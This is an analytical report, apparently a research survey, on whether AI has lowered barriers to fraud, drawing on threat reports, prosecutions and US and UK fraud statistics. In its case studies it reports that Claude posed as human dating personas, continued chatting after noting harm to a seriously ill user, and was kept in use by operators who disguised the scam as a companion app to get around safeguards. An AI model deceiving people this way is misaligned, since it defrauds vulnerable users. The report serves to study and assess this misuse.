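The company's account of compounds is not entirely consistent. The company says that victim conversations have moved from scripted human operators to AI chat, and that one person can now run hundreds of them. Later it says that compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce, and describes replacing those workers as a possible future change. Both could be true if workers now supervise AI chats, as Koorimannil seems to have done.

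### Why payment has been the scarce part

Getting paid can limit a fraud more than reaching victims does. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam emails advertising medicines, replica goods and software through to the sale, and used test purchases to identify the banks that processed the payments. Spammers had huge numbers of web addresses and hijacked computers, but a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the products. Spammers could cheaply replace a web address that a defender closed, but a bank was hard to replace.

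*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) makes a similar argument about stolen bank passwords, which far outnumber the mules available to cash them out. A thief with a password can order a transfer, but the bank can reverse it once the customer complains. The thief therefore sends the money to a mule, who withdraws it and passes it on by a method that can't be reversed. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule loses the money.

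The argument applies only partly to scams. Victims of romance-baiting send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, and nobody can simply reverse the payment. Burns Koven describes scammers who send older people to cryptocurrency machines to pay in cash. The scammers still have to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend, but they don't need a mule's bank account for every victim. A small scam that asks for a $70 bank transfer still needs those accounts.

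Specialist launderers have expanded to meet the demand. Chinese-language networks went from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets a few years ago to nearly 1,800 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's report on Chainalysis data. The amount they launder is very uncertain. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites estimates of about $16 billion from Chainalysis and more than $100 billion from TRM Labs. The Chainalysis estimate works out at around $9 million per wallet for the year. On either estimate, laundering capacity has grown a great deal, and mostly without AI as far as the published evidence shows.

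Organised groups can buy more accounts when they run out, unlike the simulated scammers of Satyam and colleagues. This weakens any argument that a fixed shortage of mules will hold fraud in check. Buying accounts and laundering money add costs and sometimes delays, but these groups will keep expanding as long as the money from extra victims covers those costs.

### Whether agents relieve the shortage

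AI seems to help most with accounts. Opening one at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange usually requires identity documents and a short video to prove that a live person is applying. TRM Labs reports that criminals sell AI-generated documents and ways to pass the video check, which buyers use to open accounts and to unfreeze ones that an exchange has blocked. This is the best evidence that AI helps scammers cash out as well as talk to victims. But exchanges also use AI to detect such fakes, and no one has published how many of the resulting accounts last long enough to be useful. Scammers can also buy all of this from vendors without using an agent framework.

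Agents could also help recruit mules. Many mules think they have taken a real job, so recruiting them, like scamming victims, takes convincing conversation. But each mule has a legal name and a bank account, and the work eventually makes both unusable. An agent that recruited ten times as many mules would also expose ten times as many real people to the banks' fraud teams.

In the ransomware operations it tracks, TRM Labs has not seen launderers use AI when they move cryptocurrency between wallets to hide its origin. Launderers had already automated that step with other software, so AI adds little. The company says the bottleneck is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, where launderers face identity checks and rely on networks of mules.

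The security company Sysdig described a July 2026 ransomware attack as the first in which an AI agent did all the technical work after the initial break-in, from stealing passwords to locking the files. But the victim had no reliable way to pay the ransom, because nobody had set up the negotiation and payment arrangements that human gangs normally prepare.

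## Published cases of AI used in fraud

A published case is an account by someone who could see what one offender did with AI, such as Sysdig's description of the ransomware attack. Most of these accounts come from AI companies, which can read what offenders type into their products, and from prosecutors, who can obtain messages and bank records.

### Six cases

Two of the six cases below come from a threat report by the AI company Anthropic (2025). In one, North Korean workers used Anthropic's model, Claude, to get and keep programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In the other, a bot on the messaging app Telegram wrote replies for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users.

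The next two cases involve groups that very likely worked from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, which OpenAI calls Operation Date Bait. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a group in or around the city of Poipet that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time.

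The fifth case, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is a Chinese app studio whose dating apps were mostly populated by AI. In the sixth, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a Ghanaian man belonged to a network that used AI software to assume false identities and took more than $8 million from elderly Americans (*Ghanaian National Charged with Running Romance Scams*). Prosecutors have yet to prove this in court.

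The fourth column of the table is a judgement, since nobody observed these offenders working without AI.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Likely alternative without AI | Money lost | Who reports it, and what they gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korean job fraud (2025) | Wrote applications, helped with interviews, did much of the programming | Posed as the employee | Trained programmers, in smaller numbers | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the whole scheme, by the FBI's estimate | Anthropic: credit for the ban; its model looks powerful |
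| Telegram reply bot (2025) | Wrote replies in several languages; improved profile pictures | Found the victims and took the money | Scripts, translators, fluent staff | Unknown | Anthropic: the same |
| Date Bait (February 2026) | Greeted people who answered adverts; wrote and translated messages | Placed the adverts, applied pressure, made the final demands | Scripts and more reception staff | Thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' own account | OpenAI: credit for the ban |
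| Poipet group (July 2026) | Wrote and translated messages; made forged documents; did office work | Ran the scams and collected the payments | Scripts, templates, translators | Unknown | OpenAI: credit for the ban |
| Dating apps (September 2026) | Held most of the conversations unsupervised; helped build the apps | Made video calls; ran the company | Perhaps 170 chat workers | Unknown | Anthropic: credit for the ban |
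| Ghanaian romance network (2023–2025) | Supplied video of invented women | Led the network and talked to victims | Stolen photographs and phone calls | More than $8 million, allegedly | U.S. Department of Justice: publicity for the prosecution |

The only totals in the table come from governments, and neither shows how much AI contributed. The Ghanaian network allegedly operated from about April 2023 to November 2025, so $8 million is roughly $250,000 a month. But the U.S. Department of Justice says that associates in Ghana communicated directly with victims, and some victims may never have seen an AI video. Prosecutors in a fraud case have to prove the deception and the payments, so they have more reason to be careful about the money than about the software.

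*Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that an American woman and Ghanaian twins have admitted their part in a dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video. Their admissions are stronger evidence than charges would be. The victims lived in half of the US states and in Germany and Austria.

AI companies have mixed motives when they report fraud. They want credit for catching offenders and may share the general incentive to call attacks sophisticated, but a company whose product helped scammers also has reason to play down how much it helped. In 2025, Anthropic called the North Korean scheme a "transformation" that AI had made possible. OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content didn't seem to be the decisive factor in the scams and influence campaigns it found, and that Date Bait probably owed much of its reach to targeted adverts.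 Each conclusion suits the company that drew it, though both could be right about their own cases.

### The dating apps

An app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps is the best-documented case of AI holding long conversations with real people for money. It advertised the apps as fully human but filled about three-quarters of the profiles with AI personas. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, during which Claude sent about 2.36 million messages.

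That is up to 94 AI messages per person, or about seven a day. Unlike Gressel and colleagues' volunteers, these people had not promised to chat every day, yet many evidently kept replying. The average could still reflect a few heavy users and many people who left after a few messages.

Without AI, the studio would have needed about 170 people to send as many messages, if each sent 1,000 a day like the trafficked worker in the earlier example. That is about half the size of the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. If software let each person send 5,000 a day, the studio would have needed 34.

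The business model also avoided the steps where agents are weakest. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the AI persona never had to ask for money. Several sellers in Squire's experiment became reluctant at that step, and scam compounds bring in their senior staff for it. The studio also didn't need a money mule for each victim, because people paid through the app.

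The operation needed things that a novice would struggle to get. It had employees, published apps under many names, and designed them to get past the app stores' reviews. It got AI access through resellers that kept replacing accounts as AI companies closed them. It faced the problems of running a software company, and Claude's help with building the apps solved only some of them.

The studio recruited gig workers to do the work that the AI couldn't. They made live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem authentic. Their typing was partly automated, with a smaller AI model suggesting three replies and the worker tapping one. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, which suggests that suspicion was common enough to cost the studio money.

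Claude's guardrails did little to stop the conversations. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed how the business made money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, it noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued.

Nobody outside the studio knows whether it made a profit, because there is no figure for what users paid. Its AI costs were probably easy to cover. At half a cent per message, two weeks of messages would cost $11,800, or 47 cents per person. One user in 20 spending about $9.50 would cover that, not counting gig workers and advertising.

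### The programmers who couldn't program

The North Korean case bears more directly on the barrier to entry. North Korea used to train its overseas programmers for years at its leading universities, which limited how many it could send. According to Anthropic, the operators it found in 2025 seemed unable to write basic code, fix errors or write a professional message in English without Claude. About 80% of their Claude use appeared to be daily work for jobs they already had.

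If that account is right, a chatbot replaced years of training. This is the clearest published example of AI helping people commit fraud they lacked the skills for. Refusals would hardly have slowed them down, because honest programmers also ask for help understanding code or improving a letter.

But these operators may have lacked only programming skill. They belonged to a state scheme that had already placed workers in foreign companies and presumably had ways to supply identities and bring the wages home. Someone acting alone would have to arrange all of this too. The fraud is also unusual because the employer receives work for its money. A model that can do the job can keep such a fraud going for months, but that ability doesn't help a scammer whose victims receive nothing.

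The evidence also has weaknesses. An AI company can see what people ask its model to do, but not what they could do without it. Someone who has Claude write all their code may be able to program but find Claude quicker, as many legitimate programmers now do. Anthropic's claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies came from public reporting. The FBI's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year covers the whole scheme, including workers who could program well.

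The same 2025 report describes an offender closer to the popular idea of a novice. This person, apparently based in the UK, advertised ransomware on dark-web forums for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. Anthropic judged the software capable. Ransomware is extortion rather than fraud, and an advertised price doesn't prove that anyone paid it. Still, this person apparently used AI to make up for missing skills, then offered a product that would let buyers do without those skills too, which is the pattern that Collier and Clayton describe.

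The Telegram bot was a similar service for romance scammers. It supplied words and pictures, and users had to do the rest of the scam themselves. Its 10,000 or more monthly users are a sign of real demand, but that figure doesn't show how many were new to fraud or how many made any money. A search of English-language forums would probably miss the bot because it was mostly in Chinese and on a messaging app.

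### Are later cases more autonomous?

OpenAI has published scam cases since early 2025. *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) describes accounts that translated and wrote short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. *Scam operations* (October 2025) describes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and engaging with victims. In its full October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI concluded that offenders were adding AI to their existing workflows, not building new ones around it.

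In the Date Bait scam, people who clicked on an advert met an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, and sent them on to Telegram. There they received both automated replies and messages from staff using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", and the scammers demanded an invented final fee before blocking them. The operation had separate departments for finding leads, receiving them and supervising staff. Like the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, it automated the early work and kept people for the demands that brought in the most money.

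OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not verify the income that the scammers claimed. The published figures also need checking. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is about $1,200.

The dating apps, which were running in April 2026, are the most automated case. Yet the Poipet group, which OpenAI described three months later, used ChatGPT in much the same way as the groups of 2025. It was also still hiring people to chat. Its members made adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits, and they kept records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, though OpenAI says it can't determine any individual's circumstances. A group with agents good enough to replace its workers would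 have little reason to recruit and hold so many.

The most automated published cases have become more autonomous, while ordinary scam groups have changed less. Part of the rise in autonomy is an artefact, because the record for the most autonomous case can only rise or stay the same as more reports are published. The evidence is also limited to a few cases from two companies that choose what to publish in different ways.

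Hacking seems to have changed faster than fraud. In the same report that describes the dating apps, Anthropic says that AI carried out or directed most of the hacking operations described there, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. One Russian-speaking group also automated opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and stored them for later use. If those accounts stay usable, they would ease the shortage of accounts that has limited fraud.

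### A demonstration by a security company

In *Reimagining Fraud Operations*, Reyes, Huq and Gariuolo describe a "scam assembly line" that they built at the security company Trend Micro to show what is possible. They used ready-made automation software to link several commercial AI services. With very little human input, the system turned a photograph of a real product into an image of a fake luxury version, wrote a sales script and produced a video in which an artificial presenter promoted the product. They conclude that AI is "eradicating the barrier for entry" to scams and that one person can now do in hours what once took a team of specialists.

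The demonstration shows that software can produce convincing adverts for goods that don't exist. But the researchers didn't publish the adverts, open a shop, contact any buyers or set up a way to be paid. They also built the system themselves, so it's unclear how long a beginner would have needed.

A scammer who never intends to deliver anything can also copy the real seller's photographs for free, as the schoolboy in Lincolnshire copied a whole shop. The advantage of using an AI presenter is therefore how much better a good video works than a stolen photograph, which nobody measured.

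Reyes and colleagues also report Trend Micro's counts of the scams it detected between June and September 2025. More than three-quarters were romance scams, and 16% were merchandise scams, the type Reyes and colleagues had rebuilt. They end by recommending two of the company's scam-detection products. The demonstration can still be correct, but it is evidence about only one step of a less common type of scam.

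### How published cases are selected

A well-documented case can establish that something happened and how much of it the AI did. For example, there is no longer any reasonable doubt that AI can keep thousands of real people talking on a dating app. But a case can't establish how common such operations are or what the offender would have done without AI.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an offender caused with AI than without it, and tries to judge the speed, scale and depth of each operation. That is the right comparison, but the company can observe only what offenders did with AI. Refusals occasionally show what happens without a particular model's help. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign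 had gone ahead without it. This was propaganda, not fraud, but a scam group that had scripts and access to other models could probably also carry on after a refusal.

Published cases alone can't show how common a kind of fraud is, because that also depends on the unpublished ones. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. This selection makes automated fraud look more common than it is. Suppose 2,000 scam operations use AI and 40 of them (2%) are mostly automated. An AI company detects half of each kind, 20 automated operations and 980 ordinary ones. It then publishes five of the automated cases, because they are striking, and ten of the ordinary ones. A third of its published cases are now about automated fraud.

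Published cases can also undercount automated operations, because a company sees only its own users. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 operations (20%) are mostly automated, but 360 of those run models on their own computers. The company can find only the other 40. If it detects and publishes at the same rates as before, it will describe five automated operations and about eight ordinary ones, much as it would if the true share were 2%.

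When offenders use several companies' models, each company sees only part of their activity. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another provider for suggested replies and a third model for pictures. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet group only after a lead from WhatsApp.

More offenders could start running their own models. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested AI agents as romance scammers in a simulated online environment. Safeguards stopped the leading models from running the scam, and very small models weren't capable enough to run it by themselves. But mid-sized downloadable models could run it and cut its cost by more than 90% compared with human labour, so the researchers expect such scams to increase.

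The 90% figure probably overstates the saving for a whole fraud, since chat workers accounted for only 37% of costs in the example Myanmar scam division. The simulated targets may have been easier or harder to deceive than real people. The dating apps show that a commercial model's safeguards can work in a test but fail when the operator disguises the scam as a companion app.

But if the finding about mid-sized models is right, the cheapest way to automate a romance scam is one that no AI company can observe. Evidence of its use would have to come from victims, informants, or computers that police seize or security companies get into, like those from which Cisco Talos collected offenders' prompts.

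## What fraud statistics can and cannot show

Fraud statistics count victims no matter which AI model the offender used, so they include operations that AI companies can't see. They measure the amount of fraud much better than they measure who commits it or how, and changes in reporting can look like changes in crime.

### Three ways to count fraud

Complaint data come from people who report a fraud. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints about online crime, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, collects reports of all kinds of fraud.

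Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026) estimates that people report 5–10% of fraud. At rates this low, a small increase in reporting can look like a large increase in fraud. If the share rose from 4.8% to 6%, reported losses would rise by 25%, almost as much as the FBI's total rose in 2025, even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

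The two American series also overlap. The FTC's database collects reports from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI's complaint centre, so a rise in both is weaker evidence of rising fraud than a rise in two independent series would be.

Some organisations try to correct for unreported fraud. The FTC estimates that the true cost to Americans in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) scaled up the FBI's figures to get $148 billion. Estimates like these depend mostly on the assumed reporting rate, so they are little use for spotting a trend.

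Victim surveys can pick up fraud that was never reported. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask a sample of people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the past 12 months, whether or not they reported them. The survey leaves out businesses and people living in places like care homes and student halls. It also counts incidents, so a £20 card fraud counts the same as the loss of someone's life savings.

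Industry databases contain the cases that companies detect. Cifas, a British non-profit, runs one for nearly 800 members, including banks, retailers, insurers and phone companies. Its count can rise because members get better at catching fraud, and it excludes any fake document good enough to fool them.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). The average loss was about $39,900 for complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 for all complaints. The FBI did not track AI in its 2023 and 2024 figures, so its data cannot yet show a trend.

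The shares probably understate how often offenders used AI, because victims can rarely tell. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* describes an operation in which the bureau contacted 4,323 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 76% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. People who believe an investment is real are unlikely to wonder whether AI wrote the messages.

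Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia using forced labour run most of it. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT at work. If groups that use AI somewhere in their work took three-quarters of the $7.2 billion, they would account for $5.4 billion, or 26% of all reported losses. That is six times the share in complaints that mention AI, but it would still not show how much AI added to the losses.

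The count can also be too high. The FBI's label covers any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about a fake fund that claimed to pick shares with AI would seem to qualify, even if people wrote every message. So would a complaint from someone who had only asked a chatbot whether they had been cheated. Many of the reports that TRM Labs counted were of this kind.

The higher average loss mostly reflects the type of fraud:

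| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that were investment fraud | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Average loss, everything else | $13,100 | $14,500 |
| Average loss overall | $20,700 | $39,900 |

If complaints that mention AI had the ordinary average loss for each crime type but kept their own mix of types, their average loss would be about $33,600. The mix therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in average loss. These figures are approximate because the FBI's tables give a crime type for only about 60% of these complaints.

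The remaining third could mean that AI helps scammers take more from each victim. It could also mean that larger operations use AI more, which is also the problem with INTERPOL's 4.5-times profit claim. Or people who lost a lot may write longer complaints and so mention AI more often.

The averages also include complaints with no reported loss. In 2024, only 256,256 of 859,532 complaints reported a loss. The average loss among those was about $65,000, compared with the FBI's average of $19,372 across all complaints. If the share with no reported loss is different for AI complaints, that alone would change the comparison.

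### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* gives totals from 2019 to 2023, and the two later reports extend the series:

| Year | Complaints | Losses | Change in losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 467,361 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | +20% |
| 2021 | 847,376 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | 800,944 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | 880,418 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
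| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, so 2022 is effectively the last year before it. Losses grew more slowly after 2022 than before. They almost tripled in the three years to 2022 (about 43% a year) and doubled in the three years after (about 27% a year).

In dollars, losses rose more in the second period ($10.6 billion) than in the first ($6.8 billion). Percentages are the fairer measure here because if AI doubled the number of attempts per offender and nothing else changed, losses would double whatever level they started from.

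The earlier period was unusual, though. The pandemic moved much of daily life online in 2020, when complaints rose by 69%, and cryptocurrency prices soared in 2021. The series can't rule out that growth would have slowed much more after 2022 without AI.

Fraud statistics can show almost nothing yet about the effect of agents. Losses grew by 26% in 2025, less than in 2024, but few offenders seem to have used agents in 2025. Coding assistants became widespread on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied only in early 2026, and the FBI has not yet published its figures for that year.

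The FTC's figures look more like an acceleration. Reported losses rose from nearly $9 billion in 2022 to over $10 billion in 2023, over $12 billion in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. The FTC attributes the growth since 2020 largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

The number of fraud reports hardly changed in 2024, at 2.6 million, but reported losses rose by 25%. The share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38% (FTC, 2025). This share would rise if scams became more persuasive, but also if people who spotted a scam in time stopped bothering to report it, perhaps because they now see so many.

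### What the victim survey found

The crime survey is the best check on the complaint data, because changes in reporting don't affect it. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the results:

| Survey year ending | Estimated fraud incidents |
| --- | --- |
| March 2017 | 3.4 million |
| March 2024 | 3.2 million |
| March 2025 | 4.2 million |
| March 2026 | 4.5 million |
| June 2026 | 4.5 million |

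In the year to March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, the ONS's estimate of fraud incidents was slightly below its 2017 level. The next year it rose by a million, or 31%. The ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) reports a further rise to 4.5 million in the year to March 2026, which was not statistically significant, although the number of victims rose by 10%. The latest release, for the year to June 2026, reports a statistically significant 11% rise from 4.1 million a year earlier.

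The survey lags behind events. People interviewed between July 2025 and June 2026 described crimes that took place between July 2024 and May 2026. The large rise in the year to March 2025 is likewise based on crimes that took place between April 2023 and February 2025. Agents that could carry out long tasks were rare then, so they can't explain much of the rise, though chatbots could have contributed.

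The type of fraud that grew makes AI a less likely cause of the latest rise. The ONS attributes the rise to bank and credit account fraud, which usually involves someone using another person's card or account details. It grew by 13% to 2.8 million incidents. All other fraud, including fake shops, advance-fee scams and investment scams, went from about 1.6 million incidents to 1.7 million, a difference that could be due to rounding. Offenders have to persuade the victim in these other frauds, so cheap AI conversation should help most there.

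AI may still have helped criminals get the card details, for example through better phishing. It may also have raised losses per victim, which a count of incidents doesn't measure. Long investment scams ruin relatively few people, so even a large increase in them would barely change a total of 4.5 million.

### What companies and banks record

Cifas's members have filed a record number of cases in each recent half-year, but the growth has been slow:

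| January to June | Cases filed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 214,000 | +15% |
| 2025 | 217,000 | +1% |
| 2026 | 220,000 | +1% |

The first two totals come from Credit Connect's *Reported fraud cases increases by 15%* (2024) and Rowe's *Fraud report*, and the third comes from Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). They are rounded down, because Cifas reports each as "more than" or "over" that number. If AI had made it much easier to apply for accounts under false names, a faster rise would be likely, unless members were failing to spot the false applications.

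Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that filings for "false identity" fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, while Cifas's intelligence still pointed to growing concern about synthetic identities. Filings may have fallen because criminals are making fewer false identities or because the false identities have become good enough to pass, and the database doesn't show which.

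Cases linked to money mules rose by 69% in the same period, to more than 13,000. Fraud is limited partly by access to mule accounts, so a real rise of that size would be important. But Cifas's *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that a new category for filing mule cases produced over 22,000 cases in 2025. Members may have been getting used to it in early 2025, which would make the later growth look larger. Cifas's director of intelligence also attributes part of the overall rise to better reporting by organisations.

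Changes in reporting can also raise the number of frauds reported to the authorities. A new national service, Report Fraud, replaced the old one in December 2025. The number of reports it received from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, rose by 79% in the year to June 2026. The ONS says this was mainly because UK Finance's members became more engaged, so the figure doesn't show that bank fraud rose by 79%.

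### Testing for an AI effect

No one seems to have published a study that uses fraud statistics to measure ChatGPT's effect. Existing before-and-after comparisons, such as the one by TRM Labs, mostly count mentions of AI rather than the amount of fraud.

A better study would compare frauds that AI should help a lot with frauds that it should help less, before and after the release. Economists call this difference-in-differences. If AI matters, the first group should pull ahead. The FBI's three-year tables allow a crude version:

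| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical support scams | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| Property and rental fraud | $0.15 billion | $0.28 billion | +89% |
| Card and cheque fraud | $0.17 billion | $0.28 billion | +63% |
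| Romance and other confidence scams | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | +67% |

In business email compromise, an offender poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment. AI can write convincing emails and clone voices for this, yet losses barely grew in two years. Card and cheque fraud, which needs much less conversation, grew by 63%. But technical support and government impersonation scams, which depend on talking to victims, more than doubled.

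The pattern doesn't fit well with what AI is good at, but the test is weak. Each complaint has only one crime type, so a romance-baiting victim may be counted under investment fraud, which would make romance scams look smaller. Companies may also have got better at checking payment requests, which would hide any effect of AI on business email fraud. The comparison is also valid only if all these crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI. Checking that would require figures by type for several years before ChatGPT, when investment fraud was probably already growing faster than most.

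Comparing countries by language could provide a cleaner test. Translation was the clearest gain that Gressel and colleagues' insiders described, so if AI has made fraud easier, scam losses should have risen fastest in countries whose languages few scammers spoke. Researchers would need victim surveys with the same questions in several countries, and would have to allow for other differences, such as how widely cryptocurrency is used.

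### Other reasons for rising losses

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in losses, since victims can't easily reverse a payment. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54%, of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud alone grew from $2.57 billion in 2022 to $7.2 billion in 2025, accounting for about 44% of the total rise in losses over those years.

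Fraud losses that didn't involve cryptocurrency grew by about 31% in 2025, faster than losses that did, so cryptocurrency doesn't explain all of the growth. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of AI, because about 74% of the losses in complaints that mention AI also involved cryptocurrency.

Scam compounds have grown over the same period. More workers would mean more conversations and more victims even if no worker used AI. Compounds also use AI, so their growth and the spread of AI would push losses up at the same time.

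Instant payments give banks less time to act. The FBI's asset recovery team, which asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, got them to freeze 71% of the money in the cases it took up in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Money moving faster could explain the drop, but the team also took over international transfers in April 2024, and those are probably harder to stop. The annual totals don't separate instant payments from slower ones, so the effect of instant payments is unknown.

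Complaint figures could rise simply because more victims report fraud. Companies such as Apple and LinkedIn now link to the FTC's reporting site. The FBI has contacted thousands of victims who didn't know about the fraud, and some of them may have filed complaints as a result. The large rise in the victim survey shows that more reporting doesn't explain the whole increase, at least in England and Wales.

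Stronger bank controls could hide an AI effect by stopping more of the attempted fraud. FF News' *Over £600 Million Stolen by Fraudsters in First Half of 2025* (2025) reports UK Finance figures showing that criminals stole £629 million, up 3% on a year earlier, while banks blocked £870 million of unauthorised payments, up 20%. Together, these figures imply that attempted theft rose by about 12%, and the stolen total alone misses most of that increase.

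People aged 60 and over also account for roughly two-thirds of the rise in American losses. The losses they reported to the FBI grew by 59% in 2025 to $7.7 billion. Scammers may have become better at finding people with savings, with or without AI.

### How large an AI effect would have to be

Losses reported to the FBI grew by 20% to 64% a year between 2019 and 2025, so a modest AI effect would not be visible in them. Growth averaged 36%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 18 percentage points. A common rule of thumb treats a result as unusual if it is at least two standard deviations from the average. By that rule, AI would have had to add about 35 percentage points to growth in a single year for its effect to stand out, or $5.9 billion on top of the 2024 total. That is more than six times the losses in complaints that mention AI.

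A smaller effect could still do a lot of harm. If AI had added 10 percentage points to the growth in losses in 2025, victims would have lost an extra $1.7 billion, and the year's growth would still have looked ordinary.

An effect that lasts for several years is only slightly easier to detect. In a comparison of the three years before ChatGPT with the three years after, AI would have to add about 29 percentage points to the annual growth in losses to be detectable. If losses would otherwise have grown by 36% a year, that would leave them almost 80% higher after three years than without AI. These thresholds are rough because they are based on only six growth rates, and they may be too low because the calculation treats each year as independent.

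The AI complaints that the FBI counted in 2025 involved $893 million in losses. If none of that money would have been lost without AI, total losses would have grown by 20% that year instead of 26%, which is still within the normal range. The true effect of AI could be larger if many victims didn't notice it, or smaller if the offenders would have stolen most of the money anyway.

The British survey can detect smaller changes. A rise from 4.2 to 4.5 million incidents was not statistically significant, but a rise from 4.1 to 4.5 million was, so the threshold seems to be around 10%, or 400,000 incidents a year. The survey can show that fraud rose, but finding the cause would take other evidence.

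### Looking for newcomers in the figures

None of these sources counts offenders, so none directly measures the barrier to entry. Many beginners could also take up fraud without adding much to total losses, as in the earlier example, where 50% more offenders raised losses by only 1%.

Newcomers would be more likely to show up in small, simple scams, such as selling furniture that doesn't exist. The FBI classifies these as non-payment and non-delivery. Complaints of this type rose by 14% in 2025, slightly less than the 17% rise in all complaints. But people who lose $70 rarely report it to the FBI, so small scams could increase without producing many complaints.

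The victim survey should catch more of the small frauds, because interviewers ask about those too. In England and Wales, the category of fraud that includes undelivered goods hardly changed in the year to June 2026. Many beginners could still have tried and failed, because a scam that nobody falls for has no victim to count. Others could have succeeded by taking victims from existing scammers, as the saturation models predict.

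The growth in very large losses that the FTC describes is better explained by established groups than by newcomers, because established groups already have ways to move $100,000 at a time.
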